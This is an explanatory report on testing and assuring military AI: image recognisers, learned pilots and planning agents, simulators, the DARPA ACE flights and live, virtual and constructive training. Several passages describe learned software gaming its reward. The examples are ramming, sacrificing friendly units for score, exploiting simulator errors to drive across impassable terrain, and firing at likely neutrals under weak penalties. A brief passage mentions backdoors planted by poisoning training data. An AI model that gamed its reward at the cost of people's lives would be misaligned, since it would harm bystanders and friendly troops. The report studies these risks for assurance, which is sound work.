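# Safety and assurance of military AI in battle and in human-machine teams

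## What does assuring an AI system for battle mean?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find targets, steer uncrewed vehicles and plan operations. Three example systems cover most of these uses. An image recogniser examines video from a drone and flags armoured vehicles to an operator, who decides how to respond. A learned pilot flies an uncrewed aircraft beside a crewed jet and takes orders from the person in the jet. A planning agent is a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, with access to a headquarters' maps, reports and software. Staff officers give it a goal, and it drafts plans over many steps, choosing its own sources and tools.

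The planning agent is the newest of these. In June 2026 the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War) launched Agent Network, a project to have AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options. The Pentagon promised rigorous testing in its announcement. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines what could back up that promise.

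Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a primer from the British government's defence research laboratory, defines assurance as gathering evidence and arranging it into a logical argument, so that decision makers can see how much confidence a system deserves. If forces accept too little assurance, they use a system before it is safe. If they hold out for more than they need, they lose the system's benefits, which in war can also lead to deaths. Assurance cannot guarantee that a system won't fail. How much a system needs depends on how likely a failure is, how bad it would be, and how many copies run for how long, which is why airliners need so much.

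### The battle space and the team

The battle space is everything that affects a military operation: land, sea, air, space, the electromagnetic spectrum, computer networks, and the friendly, hostile and civilian actors in them. Several of these usually affect an AI system at once. For example, the output of a drone's image recogniser depends on the camera, the radio link that carries the video, the weather, and any camouflage the enemy has put over its tanks.

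A human-machine team is one or more people and one or more AI systems that depend on each other to carry out a task. *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a US National Academies review of research on teams, uses this mutual dependence to distinguish a teammate from a tool. A soldier relies on a gun, a helmet and a map, but they are not teammates because they do not depend on the soldier. By that standard the learned pilot is part of a team, since the person in the jet plans around what it will do and it acts on that person's orders. The image recogniser is closer to a tool.

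The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that the word "team" leads users to expect abilities that the machine lacks, and would rather call such systems "supertools". The committee conceded that current AI falls well short of a good teammate, but kept the word because it draws attention to coordination and does not have to imply equal authority. For assurance, the label matters less than a finding from research on human teams that adding up the members' individual scores does not give the team's performance. An accurate recogniser and a skilled operator may still do badly together, for instance if the operator stops checking the flags, so testers have to test them as a pair.

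In this field, "training system" can mean the training environment (the simulator, game or dataset in which an AI system learns) or the military training system (the ranges, simulators and exercises in which people learn to fight). The learned pilot needs both, because its software learns in a training environment and human pilots then have to practise fighting beside it. Both kinds of training can take place in live, virtual and constructive (LVC) simulation, a linked exercise that mixes real people in real equipment, real people in simulators, and simulated forces.

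### How AI comes to behave in ways nobody wrote down

Developers build the image recogniser through supervised learning. They collect many images, and people label each one "armoured vehicle" or "something else". The recogniser is a long chain of arithmetic containing millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training program feeds in an image, compares the output with the label, and computes a penalty for the error, called the loss. It then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. At the end, the weights encode patterns that separated the two groups of images in the collection. If most of the armoured vehicles in those images stood in mud, the recogniser may treat mud as a sign of an armoured vehicle.

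The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes the same fault in a civilian vehicle, which brakes for any object of a certain shade of red, whatever its shape, because that shade was enough to identify stop signs.

Reinforcement learning, the likely source of the learned pilot, works without labelled answers. The software acts in a training environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its weights so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. Developers might give it a point for shooting down an opponent and take one away for being hit. Usually the software maximises a discounted total,

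$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

where $r_1$, $r_2$ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away carries a little over a third of its face value. The developers write the reward. The manoeuvres come out of trial and error, over a very large number of simulated fights. If the developers forget to charge for the loss of the software's own aircraft, ramming may score well, and training will then produce a pilot that rams.

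Language models combine the two methods. Developers first train them to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, with the actual next word serving as the label. They then typically use reinforcement learning to train the models to follow instructions and work through tasks.

All this limits what anyone can learn by reading the code. In conventional software, an engineer writes the rule and a reviewer can find it. The code of a learned system describes how to train the weights and run the arithmetic, and the same code will produce a tank recogniser or a cat recogniser depending on the training images. A reviewer could therefore approve every line without knowing whether the recogniser will flag a school bus. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI, also distinguishes manually coded logic from logic derived from training data,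 and adds that several training runs on the same inputs can produce different models.

Reading the weights does not help much either. Richard and colleagues note that the developers of the most advanced models cannot interpret how those models work internally, so evaluators mostly feed in selected inputs and observe the results, and some abilities and failures appear only after deployment. Code review still catches ordinary bugs in the software around the model. But Dstl observes that much of the specification is now in the data, so reviewers have to examine the data as well.

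Official guidance lags behind some of these methods. The Department of Defense manual, as issued in December 2024, concentrates on supervised learning and excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI (the family that includes language models) until test procedures for them mature. It therefore covers the image recogniser but not the learned pilot or the planning agent. The department's 2025 guidebook covers machines that act physically in the world, such as the learned pilot, but not decision aids that don't. The planning agent falls outside both documents, although the Pentagon has a separate guidebook for AI-enabled systems in general.

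### Safety, effectiveness and security

A system is safe if it causes no unacceptable harm, effective if the mission succeeds, and secure if it withstands deliberate attack. People often use "safe" to mean all three, which hides the conflicts between them.

Design choices that make a weapon safer for bystanders can also make it less effective. Suppose a drone passes over 1,000 vehicles, 100 of them armoured. On a loose setting, its recogniser correctly flags 95 armoured vehicles and wrongly flags 45 trucks and buses. On a strict setting, it flags 70 armoured vehicles and only 5 trucks and buses. The strict setting wrongly flags 40 fewer civilian or harmless vehicles, but it misses 30 armoured vehicles instead of 5. Friendly troops in the path of those vehicles would probably not call the strict setting safe. A more accurate recogniser could reduce both kinds of error, but someone would still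 have to choose a setting and so decide whose risk matters more.

Security can also conflict with safety. Dstl warns that an adversary could easily exploit a purely benevolent system, meaning one that always gives way to others. If the learned pilot turns aside whenever another aircraft comes close, an enemy can steer it by flying towards it.

*DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), the US Department of Defense's general rulebook for operational testing, treats effectiveness as how well a unit with the equipment can carry out its missions while an enemy interferes. It places safety under "suitability", a separate heading with fifteen considerations that also include maintainability and the human interface. Safety is arguably the hardest of the fifteen to establish, because testers can show that a system works by running it successfully, but to show that it is safe they have to show that hazards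 are absent. The Department of Defense guidebook also notes that removing the human operator removes an independent layer of protection.

### Who tests, who evaluates and who decides

Testing is collecting data on how a system behaves under stated conditions, and evaluation is judging those data against stated criteria. In the fielding decision, an official considers that judgment together with military need, cost and schedule to decide whether to put the system into operational use. Richard and colleagues note that this official is typically outside the test organisation. For the image recogniser, testers might drive forty vehicles across a range in the rain and count how many it finds. Evaluators would judge whether that count is good enough for the intended use. An official would then decide whether a brigade leaving next month should take the recogniser, and could reasonably approve one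 that fell short if the alternative were a tired soldier watching six screens.

In the United States, different bodies hold these roles. Contractors and government developmental testers test the system first, while its design can still change. Each military service has an operational test agency that reports directly to the service's chief. The agency tests the system under realistic combat conditions with typical users and evaluates the results. For programmes on an oversight list, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) monitors that work and reports on it independently. An official called the milestone decision authority makes the programme's major acquisition decisions, including whether it goes ahead. Autonomous weapons need further approval from senior Pentagon officials before fielding. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office issues guidance on how to test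 AI. It now goes by the initials SIO, after a rebranding ordered by President Trump (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

The independent part of this arrangement has become weaker, or at least harder to see. A watchdog found that staff cuts had let weapons reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, Scanlon (2026) reported in July in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. In August, DOT&E took all its public reports off its website, and members of Congress protested, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). The Pentagon defends its cuts to the office as a way to save money.

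Even after an AI system has been evaluated, someone must decide whether to field it. The Department of Defense guidebook poses the case of an autonomous system in high demand for a coming operation. The system has not been tested in some of the conditions it will probably meet, and it has already misbehaved several times, but using it now might save lives. The guidebook does not give an answer. More test data would reduce the uncertainty, but a commander would still have to judge how much risk the operation is worth.

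Evaluators can set out their reasoning so that others can check it. An assurance case is a structured argument that connects evidence to the claim that a system is acceptable for a stated use. For the image recogniser, the claim might be that it finds at least nine in ten armoured vehicles in daylight, over open farmland, in summer. Those conditions are its operating envelope. The evidence might be three weeks of trials on a test range. Evaluators then have to explain why vehicles on a friendly range resemble enemy vehicles under camouflage netting closely enough for the trial results to carry over. Richard and colleagues consider the argument the weak part of assurance cases for AI agents, because an organisation can have clear claims and plenty of test data without ever having examined whether the data support the claims.

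### What sets battle apart

AI systems are already hard to assure on roads and in civil airspace. The Department of Defense guidebook estimates that an autonomous system could face billions to trillions of combinations of weather, terrain, traffic and other conditions, and much of that would also apply to a self-driving car. In battle, the system also faces an enemy trying to make it fail. A pattern of light that fools a car's camera once in a million miles stays rare because nobody is trying to produce it, but an enemy who discovers such a pattern will produce it every day. The failure rate in peacetime trials is therefore a poor guide to the failure rate in war, unless the trials included somebody clever and motivated trying to cause failures. Attackers can cause wrong outputs by making small changes to an input that people can't see. Dstl also warns that corrupting a small part of the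 training data can plant a backdoor, a hidden weakness that an attacker can trigger later.

The same opponent makes data scarce. Developers can't record the next war the way a car company records traffic, and future adversaries hide their equipment and tactics and mislead observers about both. A military AI system will almost certainly face conditions that differ from those it learned in, a problem known as distribution shift. Friendly troops cause some of these differences. The American GBU-12 laser-guided bomb was first used against fixed targets such as buildings, until aircrews worked out how to hit moving vehicles with it. Soldiers will presumably improvise with AI too, using it in ways no one has tested.

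Communications fail in battle because the enemy attacks them. The enemy can jam the link between the learned pilot and the crewed jet or feed false information into it, and can also block satellite navigation for both aircraft. A safeguard that relies on a person intervening stops working when the link does, which may well be when the person is most needed.

In civil aviation every death is a failure, but a weapon exists to kill or destroy. Its safety claim therefore has to specify whom the system may harm, where, and on whose authority, and the evidence has to show that it harms nobody else. The claim and the evidence both depend heavily on who picks the target. The Pentagon calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The image recogniser leaves that selection to a person. The learned pilot might or might not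 meet the definition, with nearly the same software, depending on whether its designers and commanders let it choose targets.

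## Why do the simulators that train AI fall short of real battle?

An AI pilot has to lose thousands of fights before it flies well, and no air force can spare that many aircraft, so developers train it in simulation. Flight data are scarce, costly and, in defence, often classified, according to *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026). How much of the pilot's skill carries over to a real aircraft depends on how closely the simulation matches real aircraft, sensors and weapons.

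The software learns only from the rewards it collects in its training environment, so it learns nothing about whatever that environment leaves out. If the environment contains no civilians, software that would fire through a crowd scores as well as software that wouldn't. Likewise, if the simulated radio never fails, training doesn't favor an AI pilot that can cope with losing contact over one that would fly in circles.

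### Games and safety puzzles

Researchers developed much of modern reinforcement learning on games, because games have fixed rules, exact scores and fast simulators. In chess and Go, both players see the whole board, but in newer games they see less. StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build and command armies, hides enemy units that are out of sight, and DeepMind's AlphaStar still reached the highest competitive level. OpenAI's system for Dota 2, a five-against-five game, beat the world champions after ten months of training on thousands of graphics chips.

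The rules of a game are fixed, and software gets very good at exploiting them. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) cites a comparison of ten games with ten military command tasks, which found that the games and tasks were very different, mostly for this reason.

Safety researchers built their own puzzles. In DeepMind's AI Safety Gridworlds, each small board of squares isolates one kind of failure. On one board, the agent has to reach a goal without pushing a box into a corner, although its reward does not account for boxes. Safety Gym tests whether a single agent can learn by trial and error without doing anything dangerous in the process. Rivera, Lyons and colleagues (2020) objected in *TanksWorld* that each gridworld has only one AI-controlled entity, which rules out studying teams, and that most of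 the puzzles come only in their hardest version. Driving simulators are more realistic but treat safety from the point of view of one car. These environments left out mixed teams of people and machines under attack, with bystanders in the way, jammed radios, an enemy who lies, and a mission that conflicts with keeping everyone safe.

### TanksWorld

Rivera and colleagues work at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which does much of its research for the US government. Their environment puts two teams of five tanks in a closed arena with trees, rocks and buildings. A tank can drive, turn and shoot. Each team tries to destroy the other without losing its own tanks or hitting neutral ones, which wander at random.

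Every tank gets its own map, an image of 128 by 128 points in four layers: allies, visible enemies, neutral tanks and obstacles. An enemy appears on the map only if a teammate is close enough to see it and that teammate is in radio range, directly or through a chain of other tanks. Tanks that bunch up keep the radio network connected but see less of the arena. After training, researchers can test the learned behaviour under controlled distribution shift by shortening the radio range, which imitates unreliable communications, or by adding more neutral tanks.

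The APL team recorded humans playing and trained software to copy their moves, a method called behaviour cloning. The copies stand in for people as teammates of varying skill. Rivera and colleagues reasoned that software that has only partnered other software may be a poor partner for a person, who makes mistakes and has aims that the reward does not describe.

The 2020 paper describes the environment and leaves results and a competition for later. The environment omits a good deal of real battle. Radio range depends only on distance, so no enemy jams the network or feeds false positions into it. The cloned teammates copy what people did in the recordings, but they don't lose confidence in a partner that has just shot one of them. Neutral tanks have their own map layer, so the software never has to work out who is neutral. In a real war, telling who is neutral is often the hardest part, and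 some fighters disguise themselves as civilians to make it harder.

### How a reward turns into a rule of engagement

TanksWorld returns separate counts of allied, neutral and enemy kills, and researchers decide how much each is worth. In one example, Rivera and colleagues add 1 point for each enemy kill and subtract 1 whenever a tank on the team dies, kills an ally or kills a neutral. With five enemies and two neutral tanks, the score can range from −7 to 5.

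Those numbers also settle how sure a tank should be before it fires. Suppose that a shot will destroy its target, and that the target is hostile with probability $p$. An enemy kill earns 1, a neutral kill costs $w$, and holding fire earns nothing. The average score from firing is

$$p - w(1-p)$$

which is above zero when

$$p > \frac{w}{1+w}$$

With $w = 1$, firing has a positive expected reward whenever the target is more likely hostile than not. If the developers want the software to hold fire until it is 99% sure, they have to make the penalty for one neutral kill as large as the reward for 99 enemy kills.

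Holding fire may also be dangerous. Suppose a hostile tank that survives is certain to destroy the shooter, for a loss of 1 point. Holding fire then scores $-p$ on average, and the threshold falls to $w/(2+w)$.

| Penalty $w$ for a neutral kill | Firing pays above this probability, if holding fire costs nothing | Firing pays above this probability, if a surviving enemy destroys the shooter |
| --- | --- | --- |
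| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

So under the illustrative scoring, a threatened tank would gain by firing at a target with only a 40% chance of being hostile.

Commanders and lawyers carefully draft rules of engagement, the orders on when troops may open fire. The weight $w$ serves the same purpose, but a programmer may have picked it because training went smoothly with it. The rule it produces is also only approximate, because trial and error may not find the best-scoring behaviour and the software acts on its own estimate of $p$. With $w = 50$, the software should hold fire unless it is at least 98% sure. But if its recogniser reports 99% certainty and is wrong a fifth of the time, the software will fire anyway, and a fifth of those targets will be neutral. In TanksWorld, the map identifies the neutrals, so the doubt is mostly about whether one will drive into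 the line of fire.

### Learned commanders and their own troops

The same arithmetic applies to friendly losses. Goecks and colleagues, at the US Army's research laboratory, trained software to command a brigade-sized attack across a wadi, a dry riverbed with few crossing points. They built the battle in the game StarCraft II, replacing its science-fiction units with military symbols and rescaling their weapons. The attacking side earned 10 points for crossing the wadi and 10 for each enemy unit it destroyed, and lost 10 for retreating or for losing a unit. The software scored slightly better in 100 test battles than a human player did in ten, with fewer casualties.

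They then repeated the exercise in OpSim, a simulator the military uses for planning. Compared with a commander programmed from Army doctrine, the learned commander cut average friendly losses from about 4 units to 0.4 and raised enemy losses from 5.4 to 8.4. It did this with seemingly sound tactics, fighting only with its most lethal units, those with Abrams tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles, and keeping the vulnerable ones away from the enemy.

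Even so, Goecks and colleagues report that learned policies will sacrifice their own units if that raises the final score, which a human commander might find unacceptable. In OpSim, the policy lost 1 point for each friendly unit destroyed and gained 1 for each enemy unit destroyed, so giving up one company, perhaps a hundred soldiers, to destroy two raised the score. Human commanders sometimes order such sacrifices too, but they do so knowingly and have to answer for it afterwards. The Army team found its penalty for losses hard to balance against the other goals in the reward. A heavier penalty could discourage sacrifices, but if it is too heavy, the best-scoring policy is presumably never to attack.

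Less obvious settings can also change tactics. Goecks and colleagues describe an experiment by Boron and Darken in which simulated troops followed different principles of war, such as massing their forces, depending on the discount factor $\gamma$, which sets how much later rewards count.

### ARL Battlespace and deception

The same Army laboratory built ARL Battlespace to study reasoning about an opponent. In *Final Report of DEVCOM ARL Director's Future Ventures (FY21)*, Hung, Hare and colleagues (2022) judged existing AI "woefully inadequate" for complex command decisions and blamed this partly on the games it had trained on. They wanted games with several players on each side, cooperation within a side, and opportunities to bluff.

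Battlespace resembles chess on two boards, one for land and one for the air above it. Each player secretly places soldiers, tanks, trucks, an aeroplane and a flag. A unit sees only the squares next to it. Teammates share what they see and agree on orders, and then all units on both sides move at once. A side wins by capturing the enemy's flags or by destroying all its ground units, depending on the version. The designers left out hills, roads and vegetation because interesting decisions are rare in a detailed landscape, and the software spends most of its training learning to find routes.

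In one of their scenarios, a wall with two gaps divides the board. Friendly soldiers fire missiles through the left gap so that the enemy will expect an attack there, while friendly tanks go through the right one. To plan this, software has to predict what the enemy will infer from the missiles. In another scenario, two friendly tanks lose radio contact as they reach the same gap. If both go through, they may collide or shoot each other, but it may take both to beat the stronger tank on the far side. *ARL Battlespace* (Su, 2022) presents more of these gap scenarios, which simulate river crossings and bridgeheads, and announces that the laboratory has released the software as open source.

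The laboratory's pilot experiment was much more modest than the scenarios. Five people played 20 games, covering every possible pairing, against opponents that moved at random. The researchers then built simple agents that chose each action about as often as the people had, and ran them against random opponents in sets of 1,000 games. The agents won 84.5% of the flag games and 76.9% of the destruction games. When they also took account of whether a friend, an enemy or a flag was in view, they won 89.4% and 82.3%. These games could not test deception, because an opponent that moves at random cannot be misled by missiles fired through the left gap.

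Hung and colleagues attribute the lower scores in the destruction game to friendly fire. The agents had picked up the players' habit of shooting a lot, but they started from random positions, often with their own units in the way, whereas the human players had discussed a strategy before each game. TanksWorld's cloned teammates could easily have the same weakness, since cloning also copies what people did without their reasons.

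Battlespace includes bluffing, which TanksWorld lacks, but it has none of TanksWorld's neutral bystanders. People can play Battlespace alongside AI agents, but in the pilot experiment their only teammates were other people, so the experiment could not show how a person's trust in a machine partner rises and falls during a battle.

### Missing data on the enemy

Someone has to program the opponent. In the StarCraft experiments, it was sometimes a fixed script and sometimes the game's built-in player, which at its top level cheats by using information hidden from human players. Developers can also use self-play, in which the software fights copies of itself. Self-play was part of AlphaStar's training and produces strong opponents, but they share the habits and blind spots of the software they are training.

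It would be better to copy the real enemy, but adversaries hide how they would fight and mislead anyone watching. The Department of Defense says in its September 2025 guidebook on testing autonomous systems that data on how adversaries would realistically behave in a future conflict are not available. The likely result, it adds, is systems that don't work because their developers relied on wrong assumptions about the enemy.

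Misleading data are arguably worse than missing data. Suppose an adversary knows when satellites pass over its annual exercises, and always moves its air-defence vehicles in neat columns with their radars on. Developers would collect years of consistent pictures. A recogniser trained on them would score very well on pictures held back from the same collection, but might miss the same vehicles when they are parked under trees with their radars off. More years of pictures would raise its confidence without making it better at the real task. Ordinary checks on data quality, such as checking the labels, would not reveal the problem because the vehicles would be correctly labelled.

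### Speed against fidelity

Even with a perfect model of the enemy, developers would not have enough computing time to simulate everything. Using 35 processors, Goecks and colleagues ran about 12,800 StarCraft battles, or 8 million training steps, a day. Their software needed over 40 million steps to do well, so a training run took at least five days, which they considered too slow. In another simulator, OpSim, they ran 212,000 battles in 44 hours. The mission takes eight hours in real time, so running that many battles one after another at that speed would have taken more than 190 years.

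Simulators reach such speeds by leaving things out. In the StarCraft version, most units had a single weapon, whereas a real company has many. The researchers took weapon ranges from public sources, but they estimated how much damage each unit did and could absorb, and chose values that kept the fight challenging for both sides. Those choices are sensible for a game, but they give no reason to think that the same tactics would win with real weapons. The Department of Defense guidebook describes the same trade-off for autonomous vehicles, where complex terrain, physical interactions and large numbers of agents all slow the computation. Some autonomy software also runs only at normal speed, so testers lose realism when they speed up the simulation. The guidebook uses the term "reality gap" for the problems that arise when a simulation leaves out real uncertainties and interactions.

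Reinforcement learning makes this gap more dangerous because software trained to maximise reward tends to exploit the simulator's mistakes. In early runs by the Army team, armoured units learned to drive across terrain that was supposed to be impassable. The error didn't show in the score, since the units were winning. Goecks and colleagues say that such exploits often go unnoticed during training and are found only when someone studies the trained software's behaviour afterwards. They also see the exploits as a way to find faults in simulators. Tanks crossing a cliff are easy to spot, but someone watching a replay would probably not notice a missile that turns slightly tighter than the real one, even though that error would shape tactics just as surely.

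*Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) presents Tunnel, a simple environment for training AI to fly an F-16. Search, a US Air Force test pilot, notes that the big defence companies own detailed air-combat simulators, but most researchers can't get access to them, and those who can may need months to learn to modify them. Much of the detail in a flight simulator, such as cockpit layout and motion, is also there for human pilots and doesn't help software. Tunnel keeps realistic F-16 flight dynamics in under 300 lines of code and drops nearly everything else. The basic task is to fly about 1.5 nautical miles down a tunnel without touching the walls. Researchers can change the sensors or the task in days, but they learn very little about combat from any one version.

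### What happened when the software flew

The best public evidence on the reality gap in military AI comes from Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme that DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, began in 2019. In August 2020 it held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which agents from eight companies fought each other in simulated F-16s. The winner, from Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force pilot 5–0 in a simulator. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), a paper from one entrant, explains that ACE started with the dogfight, a close-range duel, because human pilots must master its basic manoeuvres before harder missions.

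In December 2022 four teams in DARPA's ACE programme loaded their AI agents into the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. The enemies and weapons in those first flights were simulated. The programme's manager, Ryan Hefron, reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results" in DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). DARPA did not say how large the differences were.

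The team made 21 test flights between that December and September 2023, according to DefenseScoop (2024). In that time it changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, Kohler (2024) reported for the Air Force in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. Some of those changes probably had nothing to do with errors in the simulator, but the number suggests that the software was far from finished when it left the simulator. An official at the Air Force Research Laboratory said it was critical to fly the agents to check how live flight differed from the simulator. With the X-62A, the team could update an agent from flight data and fly it again within hours.

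By the end, the X-62A was dogfighting crewed F-16s. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes, with the aircraft coming within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots on board could disconnect the AI, and Kohler reports that they never had to during the dogfights, though this claim does not cover all 21 flights. This is a real achievement for software that learned to fly in simulation, but the Air Force did not say who won.

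Search, whose paper appeared two years later, points out that the agents received the other aircraft's position and movements as data from that aircraft, rather than detecting it with sensors. The data came to fewer than 100 numbers, whereas real sensors can produce megabits every second. In combat, warning receivers raise false alarms, infrared cameras lose aircraft against a low-contrast sky, and an aircraft's estimate of its own position can be off by 0.8 nautical miles or more after an hour without satellite navigation. The X-62A faced no jamming and no uncooperative enemy. The programme also took years, tens of millions of dollars and hundreds of experts, which would be hard to repeat for each new type of aircraft.

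In May 2024, an AI-controlled F-16 flew Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall at more than 550 miles per hour in pursuit of a crewed jet (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). The flight showed the Air Force's confidence but added little technical evidence. Tests in April 2026 added more. In eight flights under a project called HAVE HEAT, AI agents on the X-62A used data from an infrared sensor pod to make 27 intercepts of live targets (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). This partly answers Search's complaint about sensors. However, the target was a T-38, an Air Force training jet (Ryan, 2026, *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*), so the agents still did not face a real enemy.

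The work has since spread beyond a single special aircraft. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying an ordinary F-16, fitted with a conversion kit, at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. A pilot sits in the cockpit and can take over by flipping a switch. DARPA will use converted F-16s in its next programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), which focuses on combat between groups of aircraft beyond visual range.

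The step to long-range combat is overdue. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) reports that combat beyond visual range has gradually become the main kind of air combat. AI's real flights so far have largely been close-range duels. In the autumn of 2026, Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* described mock dogfights by AI as routine and long-range combat as the next step. Simulation research is limited too, as most of its work on long-range combat still pits one aircraft against one other. James Valpiani, who was about to hand over the AIR programme, said in DARPA's July announcement that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI will perform, and whether it can be trusted, in the confusion of modern war.

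### Randomised worlds and gradual training

Developers have partial remedies for all this. One is domain randomisation, which means changing the simulator's settings at random so that the software can't depend on any one version of the world. Before each simulated fight a program draws new values for things like weather, lighting, terrain, sensor noise and the strength of the aircraft's controls. Training then looks for weights $\theta$ that maximise the average reward over all those draws,

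$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim P}\left[R(\theta, \xi)\right]$$

where $\xi$ is one set of drawn values, $P$ is the spread of values that the developers chose, and $R$ is the total reward for a fight under those values. A pilot that exploits one slightly wrong missile model will lose in most of the other draws. If the spread is wide enough, reality should look like one more draw.

The Department of Defense guidebook recommends an automated form of the method for both training and testing. It warns that the method needs a lot of computing power, that the random draws can be biased, and that an expert has to set realistic ranges. It gives no measurements of how much the method improves military systems. Goecks and colleagues also advise varying the terrain, equipment and location, but say that how much variety is enough is an open question.

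The method probably works best for physics, where engineers know roughly how far the model can be from reality. It is weaker against an enemy because it optimises average performance. If the radio fails in one simulated fight in a thousand, a pilot that crashes every time this happens loses only about a thousandth of its average score, so training does little to correct the fault. An enemy who discovers it will jam the radio in every fight. Developers can respond by making the most harmful settings more common, or by training a second program to pick them. Both approaches can only use settings that exist in the simulator, so they can't prepare the pilot for a trick that nobody has thought of.

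Curriculum training, the other common remedy, starts with an easy version of the task and makes it harder in stages. This addresses a problem with safety penalties. If a heavy penalty for hitting neutrals applies from the start, when the software is still firing more or less at random, the quickest thing for it to learn is not to fire at all.

In *The AI Arena*, Staley, Rivera and Llorens (2021) compared two ways of penalising safety violations in TanksWorld, using a system they had built for training many agents at once. Their tanks fought stationary, random, passive and aggressive opponents. One run kept the penalty at 0.3 throughout, while the other raised it from 0 to 0.3 in increments of 0.05 over 4 million training steps. The score in the fixed-penalty run levelled off just below zero, which would be consistent with the tanks having learned to avoid risk. The gradual run ended with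 a higher score.

This is decent evidence that the order of training matters. It is weaker evidence about safety, because Staley and colleagues combined safety and fighting performance into one score, which could have risen entirely because the tanks killed more enemies. The final penalty was also low, at 0.3. If an enemy kill still earned 1 point, a tank would gain on average by firing whenever the probability that its target was hostile exceeded 0.3/1.3, or about 0.23. So even after the full curriculum, it would gain by shooting at a target three times as likely to be neutral as hostile.

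## Can current military training prepare people to fight alongside AI?

Current military training can teach a fighter pilot to give orders to an uncrewed aircraft, but it is much less effective at teaching the pilot when the aircraft will carry out those orders badly. Armed forces built most of their ranges, simulators and exercises before any machine could choose its own manoeuvres. A pilot who can't predict what an AI aircraft alongside will do may be safer without it, even if it flies well.

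### How live, virtual and constructive simulation works

Large exercises often use live, virtual and constructive (LVC) simulation, three kinds of simulated combat that differ in whether the people and the equipment are real. *Evolving LVC to Include Evaluation of Human-AI Teaming Dynamics* (Loper and Sitterle, 2023) traces the idea of combining them to the US general Paul Gorman, who argued for it in 1991.

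| | Real people | Simulated people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real equipment | Live: a pilot flies a jet on a pretend mission | No official name: software flies a jet |
| Simulated equipment | Virtual: a pilot flies a simulator | Constructive: software flies a simulated jet |

In 1991 there were no examples of software flying a real jet, so that box stayed empty. Some researchers now call it "autonomy".

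A network joins the parts, and each computer on it repeatedly sends out what its objects are, where they are, how fast they are moving and whether they are firing. A pilot in a real jet can then fight an enemy that exists only in software, alongside a wingman in a simulator in another state. Engineers have to keep clocks and map coordinates aligned and make sure that events arrive in the right order, so that, for example, an aircraft isn't shown as destroyed before the missile is launched. Common standards fix the message formats, but they don't guarantee that two simulators represent the shape of a hill or the range of a radar in the same way.

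The simulated enemies date back to 1988, when a training network called SIMNET introduced "semi-automated forces" to supply extra vehicles for exercises. These forces gave preset responses to preset inputs, and people still write much of their behaviour by hand. *Generative AI Models, Agents and Tools for Multimodal Training Scenario Generation* (Dupree, Volkova and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a large scenario often takes several experts hundreds of hours of work before anyone enters it into the simulator. The paper's system, ForceGen, uses language models to draft scenarios from 11,237 files held by an Air Force training centre, and experts then check the drafts. It could give pilots more varied opponents, but it doesn't prepare them to work with an AI teammate.

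All this suits what LVC was designed for, which is improving a crew's performance with unchanging equipment against an enemy with a known set of tactics.

### What the exercises leave out

Loper and Sitterle think live, virtual and constructive (LVC) training already copes with AI whose weights stay fixed after training, since such software resembles any other automated equipment. They see a problem with systems that keep learning, which may behave differently from one month to the next. This is probably the wrong place to draw the line, because an AI pilot with fixed weights still does things nobody specified, and developers replace the weights from time to time. It makes little difference to the person in the jet whether the software learned something overnight or somebody installed a new version.

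Loper and Sitterle argue that because AI is software, an exercise can run a copy of it, so there is no reason to build a cruder imitation. This would rule out representing an AI wingman with a scripted aircraft that behaves as the AI's designers intended. Pilots who trained with the scripted aircraft would get used to a wingman that never makes the real one's mistakes.

This is good advice, but the copy will make the same mistakes as the original only if its inputs are realistic. A simulated tank arrives on an LVC network already labelled as a tank, so an image recogniser has no chance to misidentify it. To reproduce the recogniser's errors, the simulator would have to generate video with convincing glare, dust and camouflage netting. Developers face the same problem of realism when they train AI in simulation.

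Scoring is another weakness. *Building a Human-Machine Teaming Training Testbed* (Walsh, Halverson and colleagues, 2018) describes Air Force software that automatically records data such as speed, altitude and the timing of mission events. Such data can show whether the mission succeeded, but not whether the pilot noticed that the wingman had misread an order. An AI pilot's good shooting could mask poor coordination for a long time. The paper also cites research in which people and machines did better separately than together, a result that an exercise would miss if it scored only the pair.

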